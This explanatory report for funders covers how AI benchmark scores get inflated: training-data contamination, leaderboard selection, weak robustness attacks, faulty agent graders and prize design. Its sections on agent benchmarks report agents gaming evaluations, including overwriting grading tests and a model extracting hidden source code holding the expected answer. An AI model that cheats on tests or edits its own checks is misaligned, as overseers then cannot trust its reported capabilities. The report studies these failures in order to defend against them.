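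When new items are altered versions of old ones, as in MGSM-Pro, a model may score lower on them because it memorized the originals or because the new items are harder. A benchmark builder can separate these effects by writing private questions of the same type and changing the numbers in those too. If changing the numbers lowers a model's score by 15 points on the public questions and 5 on the private ones, about 10 of the 15 points probably come from prior exposure.

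### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, the version that Epoch AI runs. Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon reported their scores on it in almost every major model release. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to two problems with the test.

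Test data can reach a model through contamination of its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The grading tests for one, a Django problem, required an option called "edit_only", which the problem did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced an option with that name.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the problem text, the reference fix and the grading tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed about the specific problem. Where the evidence of contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced a reference fix, or exact wording from the problem text, for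 at least some problems.

The published examples vary in how strongly they suggest that a model was trained on the fix. When GPT-5 gave Gemini only the label of a problem, Gemini returned the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change, which it could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of a question about a missing username and produced the exact new line of code, including a password check that the fragment didn't mention. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package, but the fix deleted those lines, so any older copy of Astropy contains them. Claude's answer is good evidence that it was trained on Astropy's code but weaker evidence that it was trained on the fix.

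OpenAI does not give the number of problems on which each model did this, so we can't work out from the audit how many points contamination adds to a score. OpenAI was also retiring a test on which its rival Anthropic held the top score, although the audit found evidence of contamination in OpenAI's own model as well.

The other count is bad grading. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and a further team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 problems:

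| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the question never mentions | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

One problem had narrow tests. The task was to make a diagram tool read type hints in Python code, and the tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation". That name appeared nowhere in the question, so a working fix failed if it used any other name. Another problem had wide tests. The original programmer had fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests checked all three even though the question described only one.

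The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that a model often failed, and faulty items are concentrated among a model's failures, as they were in Humanity's Last Exam. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the full 500, which is still more than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5% to 10%. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The audit did not cover the other 362 problems. Their tests must accept some solutions, since o3 regularly passed them, but they might also accept wrong ones or require a name that o3 had memorized.

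Contamination and bad grading make each other worse. If a problem requires a function to be called "get_annotation", only someone or something that has seen the fix can know that, so the score on that problem measures memory. If all 82 faulty problems among the 500 were impossible to solve fairly, no model could score above 83.6% without having seen fixes. In a Hacker News discussion, a co-creator of SWE-bench put the top score at 93.9%. A model with that score fails about 30 problems, so it must pass at least 50 of the 82. Remembered fixes are a likely reason, but some of the 82 may also be very hard rather than impossible, and better models may be better at guessing the names a programmer would have chosen.

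A builder can use this to detect leaked answers by adding a few trap items whose official answers nobody could work out. For example, a question about the baker might leave out the number of boxes, with 4,713 as its arbitrary official answer. A model that outputs "4,713" has almost certainly had access to the answer key. The traps should not count towards the score, and they only work if nobody outside the project knows which items they are.

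*PAIChecker* (2026) argues that OpenAI missed an underlying cause. SWE-bench pairs a bug report with a code change, but the programmer may have meant the change to do more than fix that bug. Some of the changes used as reference answers are also defective. *PAIChecker* compares its own automatic checker with an earlier one, SPICE, on 644 problems from a related dataset. SPICE flagged 143 problems and the new checker flagged 281, but only 78 were flagged by both, compared with about 62 expected if each had flagged problems at random. The checkers look for different faults, so the low overlap doesn't make either of them wrong, but a funder shouldn't treat a pass from one automatic checker as proof that an item is sound.

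OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer test on which the same questioning had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026.

### Four ways to protect a test

| Defence | Protection | Cost | Loss of outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data with marker strings | Weak, and depends on developers filtering their data | Almost nothing | None |
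| Private test set | Strong while few people and companies have the items | Running the test for everyone and replacing items that leak | Large, since outsiders can't check the answers |
| Items generated afresh | Good against memorised answers, poor against practice on the template | High for the generator, then very low per item | Small if the generator is public |
| Items collected after entries close | Strongest, if entries can't change or go online | A new round of collection and checking each time, and months of waiting | Temporary, since the items can come out after scoring |

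Builders of public tests can reduce the risk but not remove it. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a test of how well models review code, takes its items from public projects over a recent six-month period. It favours less popular projects, which developers are less likely to have copied, and, like SWE-bench Pro, projects with the GPL licence. The GPL requires anyone who distributes modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms, so some developers may leave such code out of their training data. *SWE-PRBench* also excludes items that closely resemble known benchmarks. It acknowledges that some risk remains and recommends testing each model only on code changes newer than that model's training data. A six-month window protects less as new models appear, so the builder has to keep adding items. In 2023 *SWE-bench* presented this kind of renewal as one of its strengths because the collection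 process could be rerun on newer code, though someone still had to pay for that and check the results.

A private test gives better protection, but its errors can last longer. FutureHouse was able to audit Humanity's Last Exam, and engineers and programs were able to find faults in SWE-bench Verified, because the questions were public. OpenAI now favours tests such as its own GDPval, in which experts write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results, and it admits that this takes a lot of resources. A funder who chooses a private test has to pay for checks that outsiders would otherwise do for free.

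Generating new items suits the maths example well. A template for the baker with 10 to 40 boxes and 6 to 24 rolls in each has 589 combinations before anyone varies the sales, so memorising the answer "66" would help very little. But if the template is public, a developer can generate thousands of practice questions from it. A model trained on them may do well on every baker problem and still fail one about a florist that needs a different calculation. Testing on templates that were kept private would reveal this.

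Generation is less reliable when a language model writes the text. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) had a model write problem descriptions from code changes, and the model could see the fix as it wrote. Another model compared 509 of the descriptions with reference versions and found that 117 (23.0%) gave away details of how to write the fix and 12 (2.4%) gave away the solution. Such descriptions leak information about the fix even to a model that never saw them in training.

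### The K Prize

Konwinski's K Prize is the clearest test of collecting benchmark items after entries close. In December 2024, he offered $1 million of his own money for the first open-source AI to score above 90% on new SWE-bench problems. Only open models could win, and *Databricks co-founder offers $1 million prize to solve AI coding problems* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that the best entry would receive at least $50,000 whatever its score. Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, provided computing power for people who couldn't afford their own.

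Entrants in the first round of the K Prize submitted a complete system by 12 March 2025. The organisers then built the test from problems that programmers reported on GitHub after that date, so nobody could have trained on the answers. The entries also ran offline, so they couldn't search for the fix or send the questions to a developer. Konwinski reports in *K Prize round one closed; what's next* that 616 teams took part.

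The winner, Eduardo Rocha de Andrade, worked alone in Brazil and earned $50,000 for a system that fixed 9 of 120 problems, or 7.5%. ITC.ua's *The winner of the world's first vibecoding tournament solved only 7.5%* contrasts this with a top score of 75% on SWE-bench Verified at the time. Digital Watch's *New benchmark exposes limits of current AI tools* reports that "top AI models" had solved just 7.5% of the tasks.

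The top AI models did not take part in the K Prize, so that reading is wrong. The 75% on SWE-bench Verified came from a leading company's model with far more computing power, while K Prize entrants had to use smaller open models within Kaggle's limits. Engineers had also screened SWE-bench Verified to remove unclear questions and unfair tests, so the K Prize's newly collected problems may have been harder or contained more faults. With only 120 problems, the winner's score has a margin of error from about 4% to 14%. The 67.5-point gap reflects all these differences as well as contamination, and the two scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

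To measure contamination, the organisers could have run the winning system, with the same time and computing limits, on a sample of older SWE-bench problems that had gone through the same collection process. If it had fixed 9% of them, contamination would have explained very little of the gap, whereas a result of 40% would have made contamination a serious possibility. This test would have taken only some extra computing time, and a funder running a similar contest should plan for it.

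Konwinski planned to announce the first winners on 11 June but posted the result on 24 July, more than four months after entries closed. The organisers had no answers to grade against until programmers had reported and fixed new bugs. A maths contest could be much faster, because somebody can write new templates in the week after the deadline.

The 90% target was also risky for entrants. If new problems have faulty tests at the rate the audit found in SWE-bench Verified, a system that solved every fair problem and no others would score about 84% and would not win the million-dollar prize. Before setting a threshold on a test that doesn't exist yet, a funder should collect a trial set and find out what score a perfect entrant could reach.

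When the first round closed, Konwinski said that work on the next phase had begun and that the $1 million offer still stood. No result from a later round appears to have been published. Each round needs new items and new grading, so the method protects test data only as long as someone funds further rounds.

### Who may see a private test?

Some people can still read a private test, and the funder may be one of them. The best-known dispute over this concerns FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Epoch released it in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, while earlier models had scored less than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

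OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch replied in January 2025 that its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems or solutions. Epoch was also preparing a held-out set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

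There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer that keeps a promise not to train on them can still benefit from holding the questions and answers. It can test several versions of a model and announce the best, or see which branches of mathematics need more work, while its competitors can do neither. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The earlier claim could still be true, because OpenAI had used a different version of the model with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Outsiders couldn't settle the matter from what the two organisations had published.

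Epoch's held-out set was the right kind of remedy, but it would have been more convincing if it had existed before the first score. A funder that also develops models should not receive the answers. If it insists on seeing some items, the builder can give it a separate practice set and publish the names of everyone with access to the rest. The agreement should be in writing and cover choosing between models as well as training them. Contributors need to know who is paying before they start, since some may not want to help a particular company.

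### Secrecy and open-data rules

Many funders require the work they pay for to be public, as SafeBench did by default. This is reasonable because taxpayers or donors have paid for the data, other researchers can build on it, and anyone can look for mistakes. But the contamination described above starts the day a test set becomes public.

A funder can keep most of the benefits by applying the rule to different parts of the work at different times. In the maths example, the builder might write 250 templates, publish 200 with the generator and grader, and hold back 50. Outsiders could inspect the method, rebuild similar items and report errors in the public part. A rising gap between scores on the public and private templates would be a sign that developers had started training on the public ones. The private part should contain both ordinary and shifted items, because pairing a private shifted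 set with a public control set would repeat the error in the opening example.

The builder can also release each private set after a fixed period and replace it. Until then, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file) can prove that the test stayed the same throughout the contest. The hash doesn't prove that the answers are right, so the funder also needs a few outside experts to review the private items under a confidentiality agreement.

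Openness can apply to the entries as well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports a $37,500 award for open-source systems that play unfamiliar puzzle games, in a competition that scores entries on hidden games. Other people can study and improve the winning systems without seeing the hidden games. A funder with the unqualified rule "all outputs must be open" would have to reject this arrangement, so the rules should exempt test items before anyone starts work.

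## How can a score rise without the model becoming more robust?

A developer can raise a model's score on a private test without seeing the questions, by submitting many versions of the model and reporting the best result. This is gaming, because the score rises while the property it is meant to measure stays the same. Keeping the test private is therefore not enough to prevent gaming.

### Testing until the score looks good

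Suppose a funder holds back 250 shifted maths questions, and a developer tests 20 versions of a model on them, each of which would get 70% right in the long run. With 250 questions, luck typically moves a score by about 3 points either way, so the luckiest of the 20 versions will score about 75% on average. On 250 fresh questions, that version would score about 70%.

| Versions tested, all truly at 70% | Expected best score on 250 questions | Expected best score on 2,500 questions |
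|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| 20 | 75.4% | 71.7% |
| 100 | 77.3% | 72.3% |

The table assumes that each version's luck is independent. Versions of one model tend to miss the same questions, so the gain from luck is usually smaller than the table shows. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect, called the winner's curse, on 14 language-model benchmarks. Correcting for it lowered the top model's score by more than 1 point on seven of them. On 12, the test could not reliably rank several leading models against each other. Keeping a benchmark private does not prevent this inflation, because it comes from chance.

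A contestant who uses each score to plan the next submission can gain much more. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 sets of random answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, then flips every answer in the sets that score below 50%. Each set is now slightly better than guessing on these questions. A majority vote across the 400 sets gets about 69% of them right, but only 50% of any new ones. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that on an ordinary leaderboard, the gap between score and true accuracy can grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

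Their remedy is to release a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise to repeat the old one. The contestant in the example would learn almost nothing from random answers, but honest entrants would also lose feedback about small improvements. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that contestants can still badly overfit this kind of leaderboard if the test set is small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) finds that the protection can also weaken when a leaderboard tracks several criteria. Both problems often apply to robustness benchmarks, since many are small and the good ones report accuracy on ordinary and shifted data separately.

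Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and uses a second, hidden part of the test for the final ranking. In its Higgs challenge, a particle-physics contest with nearly 2,000 participants, the team in first place on the public leaderboard finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score.

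A funder can require a final test set that nobody has scored a model on before the deadline. This means paying to write and check extra questions, and making the set tiny to save money is a mistake. *MS MARCO* (2021), a benchmark for search systems, compared 5,793 public queries with 45 private ones. The top system's rank was much less certain on the private queries, as expected with a margin of error about 11 times as wide.

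### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

By 2019 developers had been testing image models on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade, so it was reasonable to suspect that much of the apparent progress came from tuning to those photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building ImageNetV2, the re-collected set that Taori and colleagues later used. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on its 10,000 photographs than on the original test set.

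The pattern across models suggests that overfitting did not cause the loss. If developers had been tuning to the old photographs, newer models should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old ones, but they gained more. From AlexNet, an early neural network, to the best model tested, accuracy rose by 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 on the new. Across all the models, each point gained on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both.

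Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the drop to how the two sets had been matched for difficulty. The matching relied on how often people agreed that a photograph fitted its label. These estimates were noisy, so choosing photographs with high estimates meant choosing some whose estimates were high by chance, as happens with scores when picking the best of 20 models. After correcting for this, 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A funder's fresh control set can be biased in the same way.

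Kaggle's record is also reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings with the final, private rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Overfitting does sometimes happen, so *MLE-bench* (2024), which measures AI agents against past Kaggle contestants, uses the private rankings.

Test size probably explains part of the good record on ImageNet. Most papers reported scores on a set of 50,000 photographs, where luck moves a score by only about 0.2 points. Luck moves a score about 14 times as much on a 250-question test, so the ImageNet record offers little reassurance to a funder of a small robustness dataset.

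### Choosing which score to publish

Chatbot Arena is a public website that scores models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let some companies test many versions privately and publish a score only for the one they chose to release. The paper counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it launched Llama 4.

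Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to see how much scores could vary by chance. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. On the Arena's scale, a 17-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, so a trivial difference in win rate was enough to move a model up several places.

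LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, and said that any company could test as many versions as the system had room for. It considers choosing a version that really is better a proper use of a leaderboard, and says that fresh votes after release gradually remove any gain from luck. It estimated that gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

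The simulation by Singh and colleagues gave a much larger gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note that accompanies the operator's reply, adds that the simulated gain depends entirely on the assumed variation between versions. LMArena's argument about size is stronger, because an 11-point gain amounts to less than 2 extra wins in every 100 votes.

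LMArena's point about overlapping margins of error is weaker, because a company that publishes the best of many scores exploits that noise. The programmer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public response had skipped the question of unpublished scores. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its main product.

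Singh and colleagues want every score published, with no option to withdraw it, and a limit on how many private versions a company can test at once, for example three. LMArena planned a milder rule. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena would label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. For a prize, the funder could log every submission, publish the number of submissions beside the winning score, and run the winner once on fresh questions. A drawback of publishing every score is that some companies will not test unreleased models if weak results become public.

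Dataset builders can also exploit luck by trying 20 ways of altering a question and submitting the one that happened to produce the largest drop in score. The Inverse Scaling Prize's reproducibility rule guards against this, but it requires making some new items.

### Defences that survive only weak attacks

A robustness score can also be too high because the tester did not look hard enough for failures. This was a persistent problem in research on adversarial examples for image classifiers. By 2021 there were more than 3,000 papers on the subject, and it was often unclear which proposed defences worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) introduced a standard test to find out which ones did.

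A classifier is robust on an image if it gives the right label under every allowed change, such as shifting each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255. Testers can't try every change, so they use pixel attacks, like those in the earlier image studies, to search for one that causes a wrong label. Finding one proves that the classifier isn't robust on that image, but finding none may mean either that it is robust or that the search was poor. The measured score is therefore an upper limit on the true score, and a weaker attack gives a higher score.

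Some defences raise the score by interfering with an attack's search for harmful changes to the input. Many attacks calculate which small change would push the classifier furthest towards a mistake. If a defence hides the information needed for this calculation or adds randomness, the attack may fail even though a different method would find harmful changes.

Averaging across attacks inflates the score further. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on 40 of 100 images and another fools it on 30 of the others. The average success rate is 35%, which suggests 65% robustness. But an attacker can use both methods, and the classifier resists both on only 30 images.

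Croce and colleagues run four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier attacks failed, and count an image towards the model's score only if all four fail. The attacks set their parameters automatically, so a researcher cannot weaken them by choosing poor settings, and the organisers repeat the test themselves. For almost every model, the score was lower than the one in the original paper.

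Developers can design defences that happen to stop a fixed set of attacks, such as the four that RobustBench runs as standard. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, and flags models that seem to need one. For one model, an attack that used only the classifier's outputs did much better than attacks with full access to its workings, which is suspicious because more information should help. Running the outputs-only attack from 30 starting points instead of one cut the model's score from 18.5% to 7.4%.

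A funder can require a strong minimum test, run by someone other than the entrant, followed by an adaptive attack on each leading entry. Each adaptive attack takes a specialist's time, and volunteers are unlikely to provide enough of it. Croce and colleagues describe an earlier project, RobustML, that relied on the research community to test defences and received too few evaluations.

The standard test also limits which defences can enter. RobustBench excludes three kinds, including those with random elements, because no standard attack measures them reliably. Croce and colleagues preferred a dependable ranking to an open one and said they would relax the rule if better tests appeared. A prize with the same rule could exclude a good defence, so the funder might offer a separate category in which excluded entries are tested individually.

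### Training for one format or one kind of shift

RobustBench tests each classifier on the type of change that its developers trained it to resist. This is a fair way to compare defences, but a high score may be weak evidence of resistance to other changes. In the image studies, resistance to pixel attacks was almost unrelated to effective robustness on new photographs.

Language models can similarly pick up the style of a test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different proportions of Chatbot Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style questions graded by a language model. Raising the proportion from 0% to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes and shows nothing about the Arena itself. This fairly limits the claim, but the experiment still shows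 how much a model can gain on one style of question without improving much elsewhere.

The version of a model on a leaderboard may not be the one that people can use. The press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were puzzled when Meta's Maverick model reached second place, because they did not find it that good. Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality".

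A model can score higher on a robustness dataset without becoming more robust if the shift has a form it can recognise. Suppose a builder adds an irrelevant sentence to every problem about the baker, always just before the final question. A developer trains a model on thousands of similar problems, and its score on the altered problems rises from 82% to 92%. The model may have learned to ignore irrelevant information or just to skip the second-last sentence. If its score falls back to 83% when the builder moves the added sentence to the beginning, the second explanation is more likely.

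Training on a known shift can be legitimate. For example, a hospital whose scanner produces blurred images has good reason to want a model trained on blurred images. The score becomes misleading when someone presents it as evidence of general robustness.

To counter this, the funder should hold back entire types of change as well as individual questions, and report a separate score for each type. Four hidden types with 250 questions each would need 1,000 additional questions, plus controls, and each score would still have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points. The funder also has to tell entrants roughly what range of conditions the test covers. Otherwise, entrants who prepared for typing errors could fairly complain if they lost because of questions in Igbo.

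### Graders that accept bad work

Agent benchmarks create more opportunities for gaming because the agent acts inside a software environment and the grader has to judge the result. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist based on two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested, and the grader should pass the result if and only if the agent completed the task.

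They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven broke the first condition, seven broke the second, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. Zhu and colleagues then measured the effect of some of the faults:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Some tasks are impossible, and an agent passes them by changing nothing | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
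| SWE-Lancer | An agent can overwrite the tests that grade it | A score of 100% is possible with no task solved |
| KernelBench | The tests vary the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | Correctness is about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores are 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites have changed since the release | One agent's score is 28 points too low |

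On τ-bench, the do-nothing agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%. Unanswerable questions in a robustness dataset can similarly reward a model for always refusing, as the Modus Tollens task rewarded always answering "Yes". A builder can avoid this by pairing each unanswerable question with a nearly identical answerable one and giving credit only when the model handles both correctly.

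OSWorld's fault lowers scores instead. Thirteen of its 46 browser tasks no longer worked, so someone comparing this year's score with last year's could wrongly conclude that the agent was fragile. Saving a fixed copy of each website prevents this but makes the test less like the real web.

The checklist also led to repairs in CVE-Bench, one of the SafeBench winners. Its grader counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a database log, even if the command had never run. This inflated scores by 32.5%. Prize judges who read a paper and look over the code could easily miss a fault like this.

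A funder can catch many of these faults by requiring tests with a few deliberately bad agents before paying. One does nothing, one guesses and one outputs every possible answer, and all three should score close to zero. Each task should also have a correct reference solution that passes. The bad agents take a few hours to build, while writing the reference solutions may take weeks. Neither check will reveal an exploit that nobody has thought of.

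### When the agent finds the exploit

Capable agents now find such exploits without help. In June 2026, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same kind of harness. It defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

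The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure penalises the model on tasks it might have solved honestly, and counting it as success gives credit for finding the answer key. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for this estimate. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the general trend that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, which makes the largest figure hard to believe. OpenAI had to approve the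 published account, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The choice of how to count cheating can distort a robustness result even more than an ordinary score. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 ordinary tasks honestly and cheats on 5, then solves 60 of 100 shifted tasks honestly and cheats on 20. If cheating counts as failure, the agent's score drops by 20 points. If it counts as success, the drop is 5 points. If the tasks it cheated on are excluded, the drop is about 9 points. An agent that cheats more when tasks get harder will therefore look more robust than it is if cheating is excluded or counted as success.

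A funder should fix the scoring rule before any results come in, and require the builder to report the cheating rate and all three scores for both ordinary and shifted tasks. If agents cheated by exploiting a particular hole, the builder should close it and rerun those tasks. Somebody also has to read the records of what the agents did. This is slow, and any cheating the reader misses still counts as success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the builder needs to use the same wording for both sets of tasks and say clearly what is off limits.

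### One model, two harnesses

Sometimes a score rises because the tester changed the harness. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model writes its own notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

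OpenAI had argued in July that the generic setup understated what its models could do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Enabling two settings to fix these problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its complaint is reasonable because its customers use the model with those settings on.

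The two headline figures for Astra also come from different levels of reasoning effort, since each is the best of six runs at different levels. At the highest level, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, a gap of about 36 points. With reasoning effort set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%. The harness therefore affected the scores more than reasoning effort did.

OpenAI used Astra's 99.9% score in its launch announcement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, then compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. This is still much higher than 7.8%, but part of the gain those outlets attributed to the model came from the software around it.

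Both harnesses are legitimate, but they suit different purposes. A company choosing a product wants to know how the whole system performs, including its memory features. A researcher testing whether a new training method makes models more robust has to keep the harness the same. For instance, a harness that corrects spelling before the model sees a question will raise scores on a typing-error test even if the model is no more robust.

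A prize should therefore rank entries on one common harness, used for both ordinary and shifted items, and publish the harness settings with every score. Entrants can also submit a second, labelled result from their own harness, in case the common one handles their model badly. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score. Its 12 runs of Astra cost about $358,500, more than SafeBench's whole prize pool, while running only the highest effort level under both harnesses cost about $43,400. A funder with less money could run the full test on the common harness and only a random sample of it on entrants' own harnesses.

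## When is a prize better than a bounty, a grant or a contract?

Someone has to pay for checking answers, writing private questions and looking for exploits before anyone knows whether the dataset is any good. The entrants pay under a prize, while the funder usually pays under a grant or a contract. Economists who study how to pay for inventions have found that the choice depends largely on what the funder knows at the start.

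Wright (1983), in *The Economics of Invention Incentives*, compared patents, prizes and research contracts. *Prizes vs Patents*, a later summary of this literature, says that the best choice depends on what the funder knows. A patent lets buyers decide what an invention is worth, but it restricts use, which defeats the purpose of a shared test. A prize avoids this restriction, but the funder has to know what a result is worth and be able to recognise it. The funder doesn't have to know who can produce the result or how, whereas writing a contract requires knowing who can do the work and roughly what it involves.

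This suggests using a prize when success is easy to verify and the funder doesn't know who can achieve it, and a grant or contract when the work is expensive and the funder knows which teams could do it. The evidence for this rule is fairly thin. In the comments on *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, a review of the research, one reviewer agreed that a prize makes sense when a suitable candidate is hard to identify, but said the literature was not clear-cut on when to choose prizes over grants.

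### How many teams should try?

A prize can also attract too many teams. Suppose a funder values a certain dataset at $200,000 and offers that amount as a prize. Each team that tries spends $20,000 and has a 30% chance of producing a good dataset, and the funder picks one winner at random from the successes. If V is the prize, p is each team's chance of success and n is the number of teams:

expected prize per team = V × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / n

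| Teams | Chance that at least one succeeds | Value added by the last team | Expected prize per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| 4 | 76% | $20,600 | $38,000 |
| 5 | 83% | $14,400 | $33,300 |
| 9 | 96% | $3,500 | $21,300 |
| 10 | 97% | $2,400 | $19,400 |

Four teams would be best, because a fifth team would spend $20,000 to add $14,400 of value. But nine teams will enter, since each can still expect to win more than it spends. The five extra teams spend $100,000 between them and add about $40,000 of value.

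The funder could avoid this by cutting the prize to $110,000, which would attract only four teams. But to choose that figure, the funder would need to know what the work costs and how often teams succeed, and a funder that knows this may know enough to pick the teams and pay them directly.

The calculation gives no value to any success after the first. That is about right for a narrow call, such as one for versions of MGSM with the numbers changed, because ten teams would write much the same templates. It is wrong for a broad call like SafeBench, whose eight winning benchmarks test different things and are each useful without the others. But a broad call is harder to judge, because the judges have to decide whether, for example, a hacking test is better than a set of jailbreaks.

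### Can the funder recognise a good dataset?

The best-studied modern prizes are for machines. *Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) examines the Progressive Automotive X PRIZE, which offered $10 million for a highly efficient vehicle. Judges can measure a car's fuel use on a track, but *A theory of grand innovation prizes* (Galasso, Mitchell and Virág, 2018) starts from the difficulty of specifying all the technical features of a breakthrough in advance.

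Datasets are harder to judge than cars. Judges can count the items and run some models on them, but they can't quickly tell whether the official answers are right, whether the builder discarded inconvenient items, or whether the test will still be hard next year. Outsiders found many of the errors in Humanity's Last Exam only after its release. The Modus Tollens dataset passed a human check although the answer to every question was "Yes".

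Prizes for high scores fit the theory much better than prizes for creating the test itself. The K Prize could promise $1 million for scoring 90% on a future test because anyone can see whether a system has reached 90%, if the test is sound. Payments for breaking a model's defences also fit, since a successful attack is usually easy to confirm.

Bad labels are hard to see under a contract too, but the funder has time to look for them. The funder can ask for pilot results, inspect the rejected items and stop the work if the shift doesn't affect accuracy. A prize judge usually sees only the finished dataset, prepared by someone with a reason to hide its faults.

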